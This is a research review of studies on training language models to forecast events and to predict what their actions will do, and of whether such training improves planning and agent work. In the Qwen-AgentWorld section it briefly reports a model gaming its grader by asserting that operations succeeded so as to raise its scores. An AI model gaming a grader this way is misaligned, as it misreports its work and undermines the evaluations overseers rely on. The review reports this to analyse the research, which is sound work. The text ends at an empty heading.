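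In ForecastBench-Sim, the forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60, with tables of each civilization's cities, money and technologies. It then answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270, such as how likely a civilization is to have more than 25 cities at turn 240. Lee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of forecast: what will happen, what will happen in games where some event occurs naturally, and what will happen if the experimenter causes the event. They have published results for the first kind and small pilots for the third. They have not yet released questions of the second kind, so nobody can use the benchmark to measure how far a model confuses the second kind with the third.

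The pilots used two interventions, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models forecast the same quantities with and without being told about the intervention, and Lee and colleagues checked both sets of forecasts against the altered game. All nine models were more accurate on average when told about the intervention. The gains, apparently in Brier points, were 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

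These gains are real but modest, and the results of a control experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 were less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues cite this as evidence that the model responds to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". It may also mean that the switch changed the game a great deal and that the model adjusted in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations, and current models may do better than the 2025 models they tested.

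Models that forecast real events well also tended to do well on the ordinary Freeciv questions. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores on ForecastBench-Sim and on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But ForecastBench-Sim scores had a correlation of 0.48 with a general index of capabilities, for a nearly identical set of models, so the link may reflect general ability. Lee and colleagues published no such correlation for the interventions.

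A second paper from the same group suggests that some forecasting habits could harm a planner. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. On Freeciv questions 30 turns ahead, more capable models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.67). At 210 turns ahead, they tended to be less accurate (−0.42).

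To find out why, Merrill and colleagues simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention reduced transmission. The models saw only the growth phase, as unlabelled numbers. The more capable ones again did worse (−0.62), because they recognised the exponential trend and extended the upper end of their range along it. When growth was linear before the drop, the more capable models did better (0.61). In one real case, Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but decided to follow the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

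The models in these tests weren't told that anyone would intervene, so the results show whether they anticipated a change, not whether they could predict its effects. Background knowledge sometimes helps. When the models were told which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, the more capable ones again did better. But plans are often meant to break a trend, and training on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score may not teach a model to expect breaks, because the more capable models scored better on yes-or-no Freeciv questions even at long range.

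### Predicting the results of experiments

Randomized experiments provide many more causal questions with known answers. Researchers assign people to a treatment by chance, so the assignment is unrelated to who was likely to do well anyway, and the difference in outcomes between the groups measures the effect of the treatment. A model that predicts the results is therefore predicting the effects of interventions, though ones that other people designed and carried out.

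Language models are fairly good at predicting the effects of experimental treatments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of people would respond to each version of a survey, and took the difference between the simulated responses as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including for studies that were not yet public at the model's training cutoff, and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. However, the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. This matters little for ranking treatments, because the error is shared by all of them, but it matters a lot for deciding whether a treatment is worth its cost.

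Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on a wider range of interventions. She gave the models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access. To keep the answers out of the training data, she tested each model only on papers whose results first appeared after its reported cutoff. Nearly all of the studies were randomized.

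GPT-6 Astra, the newest model Vivalt tested, made 862 predictions for 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. She measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that outcomes as different as income and school attendance could be compared. Half of the predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. The average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of the error comes from the experiments, since a study with a limited number of participants measures its effect imprecisely. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, the model's average squared error was 0.0145, compared with 0.038 and 0.032 for the two benchmarks.

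The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain 80% of the results, and for five of the six models the ranges contained between 75% and 83%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors. Such ranges would help a planner correct for the optimizer's curse.

These are good results, but they come from favourable conditions. Vivalt kept only effects that she could match to a registered plan, and studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. The plans also make prediction easier by describing the treatment, the people and the outcome, whereas an agent facing a broken server has to work out the equivalent for itself. Newer models improved only a little. On the same 21 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average squared error of 0.0226, against 0.0213 for Astra. The study didn't compare any model with and without event-forecasting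 training, so it doesn't show whether such training helps.

Other studies suggest that models are weaker on the details that matter most for choosing an action. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on language models as interviewers, cites *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) as reporting about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments. It also cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, which recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the average effect of a treatment, and an interaction is a difference in that effect between circumstances. In the restart example, the main effect is almost nothing, 9.5% against 9.8%. The agent needs to know the interaction, which is that restarting helps during a fault and hurts otherwise.

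Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show that models can predict outcomes accurately but effects poorly. They had three models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour on climate. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as those of standard regressions, but their errors in predicting how much each intervention changed the answers were 2.1 times as large.

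Li and Ji then chose the prompt that gave the most accurate individual answers, using only people who had received no intervention. This prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error in the estimated effect on behaviour rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. The models were small, cheap and older than those in Vivalt's study, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about current systems. But more accurate individual answers can come with less accurate effect estimates in a model of any size, because people's answers vary for many reasons other than the intervention. A forecaster can get most of that variation right while getting the effect wrong.

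Training on experimental data might help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human responses 36% more closely. But this measures how well the model predicts responses, and Li and Ji's results are a reason not to assume that its estimates of effects improved equally.

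### Building a causal forecast from conditional ones

Astral Codex Ten reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute respond to the whole problem by arguing that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts. If an economic slump makes the opposition more likely to win and also continues after the election, the forecaster can make separate forecasts for a slump and for no slump, comparing an opposition win with a loss in each case. The forecaster can do the same for a war, the president's popularity and so on. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI system.

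The restart example shows that this can work. The forecaster estimates the risk after a restart separately for nights with a fault (50%) and without one (5%). It then averages the two, weighting them by how common faults are on all nights (10%) rather than on nights with a restart (67%). The result is 9.5%, the correct causal forecast.

The method works only if the list of variables includes every important common cause of the choice and the outcome, and there is no general test for whether one is missing. The list must also leave out anything the choice causes. For example, comparing only nights with the same amount of free memory after the decision would hide the benefit of a restart, which works by freeing memory. Each combination of the variables also has to be possible under both choices, and the forecasts for it have to be accurate. Every combination occurs at least sometimes in the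 shop's logs, but for elections most of the 1,024 combinations have never occurred, so the forecaster has to estimate those from its own understanding of what causes what. Combining the forecasts helps to organise that understanding but can't replace it.

FutureSearch changes the question instead of using the list of variables. Its forecaster imagines advising a decision maker and forecasts the outcome under each option. The company says that this gives causal forecasts if one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision comes soon and it is hard to reverse. These conditions make sense because they give the forecaster most of what the decision maker knows, so it can infer little more about the world from the choice itself. An agent choosing its next command usually meets the first three conditions, and often the fourth.

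A causal forecast in Pearl's sense can be scored if the experimenter can assign the choice at random or rerun the situation. *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a world in which a policy changes and everything else stays the same will never exist, which would make causal forecasts impossible to score. That is a fair criticism of forecasts that hold all else equal, but a causal forecast in Pearl's sense lets everything that follows from the choice change as it would in reality. FutureSearch instructs its forecaster to forecast this way.

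FutureSearch says its method appears to work as well as a great human adviser, but it bases this on reading the forecaster's reasoning, not on comparisons with known effects. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already combines many conditional forecasts into causal ones, and that there are no studies of how well this works. Researchers could run such a study in Freeciv by collecting forecasts by both methods before a change of government, then reloading the saved game and playing it many times with and without the change.

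## Experiments that train models to forecast events

At least eight research groups have trained language models to forecast real events since 2025, and in nearly every case the models then forecast new events better than before. This improvement is weak evidence that the training helps with planning if the models only learned how elections and oil prices usually turn out. But they could also have improved by learning to search better, revise their estimates more sensibly or state better calibrated probabilities. An agent could use those skills on almost any task, so the source of the improvement matters more for judging the effect on planning than its size.

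### How the experiments work

A language model knows little about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting text to train it on. Researchers ask it to forecast events that happened after the cutoff, because they already know the outcomes and can score the forecasts immediately.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. They put news headlines in the prompt and used the Brier score as the reward. In a follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues generated 5,120 yes-or-no training questions from news articles, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. A separate model looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. They tested the trained model on questions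 with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) mostly used questions with short written answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, because a model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right with bad reasoning. They turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions and trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the model saw up to five excerpts per question from articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date. The 302 test questions covered May to August 2025 and came from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions.

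Over 40% of the questions that the software first selected contained the answer in their text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for clues in the wording. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the leaked answers.

Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3, the family of open models that they and Turtel's 2026 team both trained, has no official knowledge cutoff. They therefore tested only on events after the models' release in April 2025. Turtel's team tested on forecasts dated from February, so its model's original training data may have included some of the outcomes. The untrained model would have had the same information, but training to forecast may have taught the model to use it.

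*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking about the next day. Each evening for eight days, the system gave 500 new yes-or-no questions to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, waited for the outcomes, and then updated the models. However, it had to discard about 36% of the questions because their outcomes weren't available a day later.

Han and colleagues' models also did their own web searches, as did the models in three other studies. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) gave a model up to ten turns to search, read pages and fetch economic data, and filtered out anything published after the forecast date. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast the same event on several dates, with more news available each time. These searches change what the models know but don't affect the events they forecast.

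Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, rewarded an agent for how it made its forecasts, not for whether they proved correct. At the end of each stage of its work, the agent writes down its current probabilities, the evidence, what it has searched for and what to check next, and the software deletes the rest of the record. Another model grades each stage against a checklist, such as whether the searches addressed the open points and whether changes in probability followed from the evidence. Invented facts earn the lowest grade.

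| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | Source of evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14 billion | About 110,000 | Headlines in the prompt | Brier score |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 32 billion | 5,120 | News in the prompt | Logarithm of the probability given to what happened |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | About 54,000 | Up to five excerpts in the prompt | Correct answer plus Brier score |
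| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | 500 a day for eight days | Model searches | Brier score |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | 2,113 | Model searches | Brier score |
| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 events on 3,965 dates | Model searches | Brier score |
| Chai and colleagues | 35 billion | Live questions without outcomes | Model searches | Checklist grade |

Chandak and colleagues' reward shows how a scoring rule that favors honest confidence can still train a model poorly. The model gives one answer and its confidence q. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. That maximum is only p², so on a hard question where the model's best guess is right 10% of the time, an honest guess scores 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering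 "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11 and keeps q = p the best choice. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

### Gains on new questions

On 293 Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score of Turtel and colleagues' 2026 model from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). A model seven times its size scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model gave 0.239, so extra attempts can't explain the gain. But the untrained model was only slightly better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

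Much of the gain seems to have come from better calibration. Researchers often measure calibration error by grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the gaps between those probabilities and how often the events happened. Training cut this error from 0.218 to 0.104. An average gap of 0.218 adds roughly 0.218², or 0.047, to the Brier score, and often more, while training lowered the score by 0.068 in total. So a simple rule that replaces each stated probability with how often events given that probability happened could have produced roughly two-thirds of the improvement, without any better understanding of the events. The same rough calculation also gives about two-thirds for the 500 automatically written test questions.

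Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their model beat four leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, by a score of 0.254 to 0.256 (lower is better). However, always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market scored 0.189 on them. Part of the gain from training came from the model answering more questions. It submitted forecasts on 79% of them before training and on nearly all of them afterwards.

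Chandak and colleagues report a better Brier score for OpenForecaster than for GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model fifteen times its size. Training on their questions also raised the accuracy of an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. Four of the other studies compared trained models with market prices. Some used Polymarket prices as a benchmark for finished forecasts, and others let models see the price. None of the trained models in either group reliably beat the market.

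### From one question format to another

Training a model to forecast with one question format does not reliably improve its forecasts in another. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of the same model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 questions with written answers, or 10,000 of each, then tested them on both kinds. On questions with written answers, the model scored −0.009 before training, on a scale where higher is better. Its score rose to 0.086 after training on written answers and to 0.065 after mixed training, but only to 0.004 after training on yes-or-no questions. Training only on written answers did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. To get good results on both kinds of question, the researchers had to put them in separate training batches.

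Han and colleagues report the opposite. They trained three models only on yes-or-no questions and tested them on a daily benchmark that also includes multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options and questions with numerical answers. All three scored higher overall than before training, and in some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

The difference may come from searching. Han and colleagues' models practised finding information, which helps with any kind of question, while Chandak and colleagues' models were given excerpts. But the evidence for transfer in FutureWorld is weak. The comparison covers only five days, with at most 50 questions a day. The scores combine all four formats, so a gain on yes-or-no questions could account for part of the improvement. The researchers also didn't block prediction markets and betting sites, so a model could have improved by learning to look up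 the odds. That wouldn't help it predict the effects of an action such as restarting a particular server, because nobody publishes odds on those.

### Searching and updating

Ye and colleagues ran the best test of where the gains come from. On 230 new events, training lowered their model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability. Their score sums the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the other scores in this section. They then saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found and asked several models to forecast from each set without searching.

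| Model making the forecast | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every model did better by 0.011 to 0.016 with the articles the trained model had found. The training therefore improved searching in a way that also helped unrelated models. But the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both read the same articles, so better searching accounts for only about a fifth of the total gain.

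The larger gain, from turning evidence into probabilities, is harder to interpret because more than half of it (0.035) appears even when the model has no articles to read. This part may come from a general habit of stating less extreme probabilities or from knowledge of how Polymarket questions tend to resolve, and the experiment can't separate the two. An agent could reuse only the habit. Afifi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment by the start-up Mantic, where a model gained 7 points on a Metaculus scale when trained with research notes and 3 points when trained without them.

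Training on supplied evidence may even make a model worse at research. Ye and colleagues applied Chandak and colleagues' training method to GLM-4.5-Air and then let it search. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score on the 230 events was slightly worse (0.765 after training against 0.731 before, within the margin of error), although it improved on a second benchmark. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training a model on forecasting alone and testing it as an agent, and the results were mixed even though the agent's task was still forecasting.

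Changes in how much a model searches are a poor measure of skill, because training can make it search more or less. In *Do Your Own Research*, search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as discipline, since the trained model repeated fewer failed searches. But the software allowed only three searches per question, so some of the untrained model's attempts must have exceeded the limit. Calibration error fell by 30 to 40% across their experiments, including from 0.170 to 0.103 in one with searching switched off, so the gain doesn't depend on better searching. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), by contrast, a model trained to imitate a larger model's research went from 1.4 to 3.7 tool calls per forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 on Ye and colleagues' scale, where 0.749 is only slightly better than the score for giving every answer the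 same probability.

There is less evidence about updating forecasts. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates for each event worked better than training on one date with the same number of training updates (0.626 against 0.668). The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome. But letting the model carry a notebook of its beliefs from one date to the next did not help. They suggest this is because the model earned a separate reward for each forecast, so it got no credit for notes that proved useful later. An agent repairing a server faces the same problem, since an early command may matter only ten steps later.

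Chai and colleagues got more from note-taking. On 126 Polymarket questions, their staged summaries improved an untrained model's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193. Training it to imitate good examples improved the score to 0.162, and reinforcement learning with the checklist improved it to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market price. On ForecastBench, the same checklist training barely improved a model without the summaries (0.198 to 0.197), while the best model with summaries scored 0.151. An agent could use such summaries on any long task, but most of the gain on the Polymarket questions came before reinforcement learning.

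The case for grading the research process instead of the outcome is weaker. In 150 research runs on 30 live questions, Chai and colleagues found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning quality. The finding could also mean that these errors do little harm to forecasts, and 30 questions are too few to tell.

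### How a training algorithm can cause overconfidence

Forecasting training usually improves calibration, but one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can make it worse. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced, has the model answer the same question several times. It scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the resulting number.

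Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates at a similar size for different questions, which is often convenient. It causes trouble when the outcome is random. Suppose the chance that the provider's network fails tonight is 20%, and half of the model's answers say 10% while the other half say 30%. With the negative Brier score as the reward:

| | Network fails (20% of nights) | Network works (80% of nights) |
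|---|---|---|
| Reward for answering 10% | −0.81 | −0.01 |
| Reward for answering 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 |
| Difference | 0.32 in favour of 30% | 0.08 in favour of 10% |
| Difference after dividing by the standard deviation | 2 in favour of 30% | 2 in favour of 10% |

Without the division, the average push towards 30% is 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 and the average push towards 10% is 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. They cancel, so the model's forecasts stay centred on the true chance. With the division, a failure and a quiet night push equally hard, because it removes the heavier penalty for a confident forecast that turns out wrong. Quiet nights are four times as common, so the average pushes become 0.4 towards 30% and 1.6 towards 10%, and the model's forecasts move towards 10%.

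Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that the training then favours. It divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, the division gives 0.2 / 0.16 = 1.25 for a failure and 0.8 / 0.04 = 20 for a quiet night, so the training favours a forecast of 1.25 / 21.25, or about 6%. As the forecasts fall, the formula gives still lower values. If the answers stay close together, the training pushes forecasts towards zero for any event with a chance below 50%, and towards 100% for any likelier event. A small constant that programmers add to the standard deviation limits the effect once the answers are nearly identical. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability to the wrong answer.

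In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec trained models to predict random yes-or-no outcomes. They found that models trained with GRPO were highly overconfident, while models trained with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, were well calibrated. PPO compares each answer's reward with a separate network's estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the model's other answers.

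The simplest remedy is to subtract the average without dividing. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 model, OpenForecaster and AlphaBet all used this version. Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division, using two different scoring rules as the reward. Under both rules, the division made the forecasts steadily worse. It harmed the calibration of the probabilities, but the models picked the right outcome about as often and were no worse at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

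*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) instead removes the randomness by rewarding the model for matching the current Polymarket price rather than the eventual outcome. To test whether random outcomes hinder learning, Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and replaced it with a randomly drawn 0 or 100. In one run the model learned almost as well as with the true answers, and in another it did little better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. Levy describes GRPO with the division included, so the algorithm may have caused some of this difficulty. After training on prices, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters made forecasts closer to the market's than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But this method teaches a model to match a crowd's forecasts, which an agent won't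 have for the effects of its next command.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training may also push a model's forecasts towards 0% and 100%. It treats this drift as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and recommends stopping training early. Repeating questions may be one cause, because the model can memorise their outcomes. Afifi and colleagues trained on each question once, while Chandak and colleagues trained on each five times.

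### Calibration outside forecasting

Of these groups, only Chandak and colleagues report results on tasks that don't involve the future. They tested OpenForecaster, without giving it any articles, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general academic knowledge. The model's calibration improved on all three, meaning it had become better at stating how likely its answers were to be right.

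An earlier abstract of the same work states that the training reduces hallucinations, meaning false answers presented as fact, on SimpleQA, but gives no figure. The full paper claims only that better calibration can be used to reduce them. For example, a rule could substitute "I do not know" for any answer the model gives a probability below 10%. This prevents false answers only if the model's probabilities are accurate. The training seems to make them more accurate, but it doesn't give the model more facts.

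The SimpleQA result is the best evidence that event forecasting can teach a skill that an agent could use. An agent that knows when it is probably wrong about a fact might also know when it is probably wrong about a command. But answering SimpleQA questions is close to the training task, since the model gives one short answer and a probability in both cases, while an agent usually has to notice its doubts without being asked for a probability.

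Chandak and colleagues also found that the training didn't make the model's forecasts for related events consistent in every way. Errors in which the probability of two events together clashed with their separate probabilities fell by 75% on one measure. On the same measure, errors in which the probabilities that something would and wouldn't happen didn't add up to 100% grew by 46%. Over all the tests, errors fell by 15% on that measure and by 4% on another. The paper's main text gives larger improvements, 44% and 19%, which don't match the detailed results in the appendix. A planner with this weakness could estimate a repair's chance of success differently depending on whether it asks if the repair will work or if it will fail.

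### What nobody has tested

No published study appears to have taken a model trained to forecast events and tested it on coding, web browsing, general tool use or planning. None of the main papers seems to include such a test, though one may exist elsewhere, since the field is new and moves quickly. The nearest work, such as *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trains agents to predict their own actions and belongs with the experiments on predicting the results of actions.

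The missing tests are technically feasible. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks and then measured it on five independent sets of tasks. It improved significantly on the five sets combined, and also on the three released after they had collected the training data. Researchers could test a forecasting model the same way. Turtel and colleagues (2026) and Chandak and colleagues have both published their trained models, so anyone could compare these with the versions from before forecasting training on a standard set of agent tasks, without training anything.

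That comparison would show whether the models changed, but not whether training on forecasting caused the change. None of the existing experiments includes the most important control for a clean test of far transfer, a copy of the model that gets the same amount of reinforcement learning on a task that doesn't involve forecasting.

The same problem affects the results on SimpleQA. Damani and colleagues had already used the Brier part of Chandak and colleagues' reward to train models on short-answer questions in other domains. A model trained with this reward on ordinary factual questions might have become just as well calibrated, in which case training on future events in particular was not what helped. A control copy trained with the same reward on facts from the same news articles would show whether this is the case.

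Comparing the trained model with an untrained one whose probabilities have been corrected by a fixed rule would also show how much of the gain is simple recalibration. Each training run needs repeating, since Levy's two runs with random outcomes gave quite different results. None of this would take much computing by the standards of the field. Chandak and colleagues estimate that OpenForecaster's final training run took about 1,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and a matched control would take about the same.

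## Experiments that train models to predict the results of actions

When an agent repairing a server types a command, the server prints text that records what the command did. Researchers can turn these records into training questions by showing a model the history up to some step and the next command, then asking it to write the server's output. This task, called next-state prediction, is a form of action-conditioned prediction, which is what a planner needs. These experiments therefore test the link between predicting and acting much more directly than the event-forecasting experiments do.

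A repair attempt with 30 steps yields 30 questions about what a command will do, and each is answered as soon as the command runs. Because the agent chooses the commands itself, training on these records also rewards it for correctly predicting what the kinds of commands it tries will cause.

Researchers train models on these questions in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the real reply. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. It penalises a model for failing to guess a random order number just as it does for failing to foresee that a restart won't work. In reinforcement learning, the model reasons, then writes a complete predicted reply, which a scoring rule compares with the real one. This method can avoid penalising a wrong order number, but only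 if the scoring rule distinguishes the details that matter from those that don't.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

The largest experiment is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained two world models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million records of agents at work. The records cover seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, software projects, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and outside tools called through a standard interface named MCP.

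The training had three stages: further pretraining on the records, supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning on about 92,000 records. In the last stage, another language model graded each predicted reply from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. These grades counted nine times as much as exact checks by a program. The model learned to exploit the grader by adding claims that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, which raised its grades without improving its predictions. The exact checks were one of the remedies for this.

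The team removed steps where nothing changed from the phone, browser and desktop data, because those steps would teach the model to copy the previous screen whatever the action was. Event-forecasting bots, by contrast, are advised to lean towards the status quo, because this improves forecasts of news.

In the test relevant to planning, the team started with an in-house checkpoint of its 35-billion-parameter model that had been through general pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but had not been trained to predict environments. It then trained this checkpoint with only the reinforcement learning stage. For each training question, the model read a history and an action, reasoned, and wrote the predicted reply in a single turn, without calling tools. The team then tested the model as an agent, with no further training.

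| Benchmark | Typical task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work in a command-line terminal | 33.25 | 39.55 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix a problem in a software project | 64.47 | 67.86 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix a harder problem in a software project | 42.18 | 47.42 |
| WideSearch | Collect facts from the web into a table | 33.38 | 46.17 |
| Claw-Eval | Handle office work such as email and scheduling | 53.60 | 64.88 |
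| QwenClawBench | Similar office work | 39.76 | 49.43 |
| BFCL v4 | Call software functions correctly | 62.29 | 71.25 |

Every score rose, although the model had practised only prediction. The team counts the last three benchmarks as outside the training domains, but BFCL may be closer to them, because one of the seven training environments consists of tool calls in a similar format. Within BFCL, the model gained 15.5 points on web search and 13.1 on conversations with several turns, but only about 2 on the parts that mostly test one-off function calls. The model could have become better at predicting consequences, which would help most where one step affects the next, or it could simply have become better at long tasks.

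The team also looked for signs that the model used its predictions. On Terminal-Bench tasks, they found the steps where the model's written reasoning explicitly predicted what the environment would do, and checked those predictions against what happened. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

In one example, the agent has to set up a mailing list, but the mail server keeps rejecting the list's address as unknown. The untrained model wrongly predicts that the server decides where to route a message before it checks whether the recipient exists. The model therefore keeps changing the routing settings until time runs out. The trained model predicts that the check comes first, adds the address to the table of known recipients and completes the task.

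### What the comparison leaves open

This test compares the trained model only with its checkpoint from before training. The main experiments include no copy that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else, such as mathematics or factual questions about the same records, and such a copy might also have improved as an agent. The team says that next-state prediction exercises reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and the handling of long texts, but other demanding tasks exercise these too.

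The same paper also reports scores for the ordinary Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, apparently the finished version of the same model. It scores 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, while the checkpoint reached 64.88 and 49.43 after prediction training. Prediction training, without any agent tasks, thus brought an unfinished model roughly to the level the company had already reached by its usual methods. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the training would improve a finished agent.

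The team ran the software tasks with its own agent program, corrected several faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and allowed three hours for each Terminal-Bench task. Both copies worked under the same conditions, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with other developers' scores. Most scores are averages over three or five test runs, but the BFCL score comes from one run. The paper gives results for a single trained model without margins of error, so the smaller gains, such as 3.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, are the least certain.

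The rise in correct predictions is also hard to interpret, because the model decides when to write down a prediction. It could raise the share that are correct by making more predictions about easy steps. Even if its predictions did improve, the model may have become more capable in general, which would improve both its predictions and its actions. The mailing-list example shows how a correct prediction can lead to a repair, but the team chose it as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

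A further experiment tested whether prediction skill carries over between environments. The team trained the checkpoint with reinforcement learning on terminal records alone, then scored the quality of its predictions from 0 to 100 in four domains.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal (the only training domain) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
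| Tools called through MCP | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team attributes the transfer to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. That explanation fits software engineering, where agents also run commands, but it fits web search less well because terminal records contain little about what a search engine returns. The gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very early for a model to have learned much about the world. The model may instead have learned to write complete, well-formatted predictions, which earn higher grades in every domain. The scores also measure only predictions, so the experiment shows transfer to similar prediction tasks but doesn't show that the model acts better.

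### Training agents inside a predicted world

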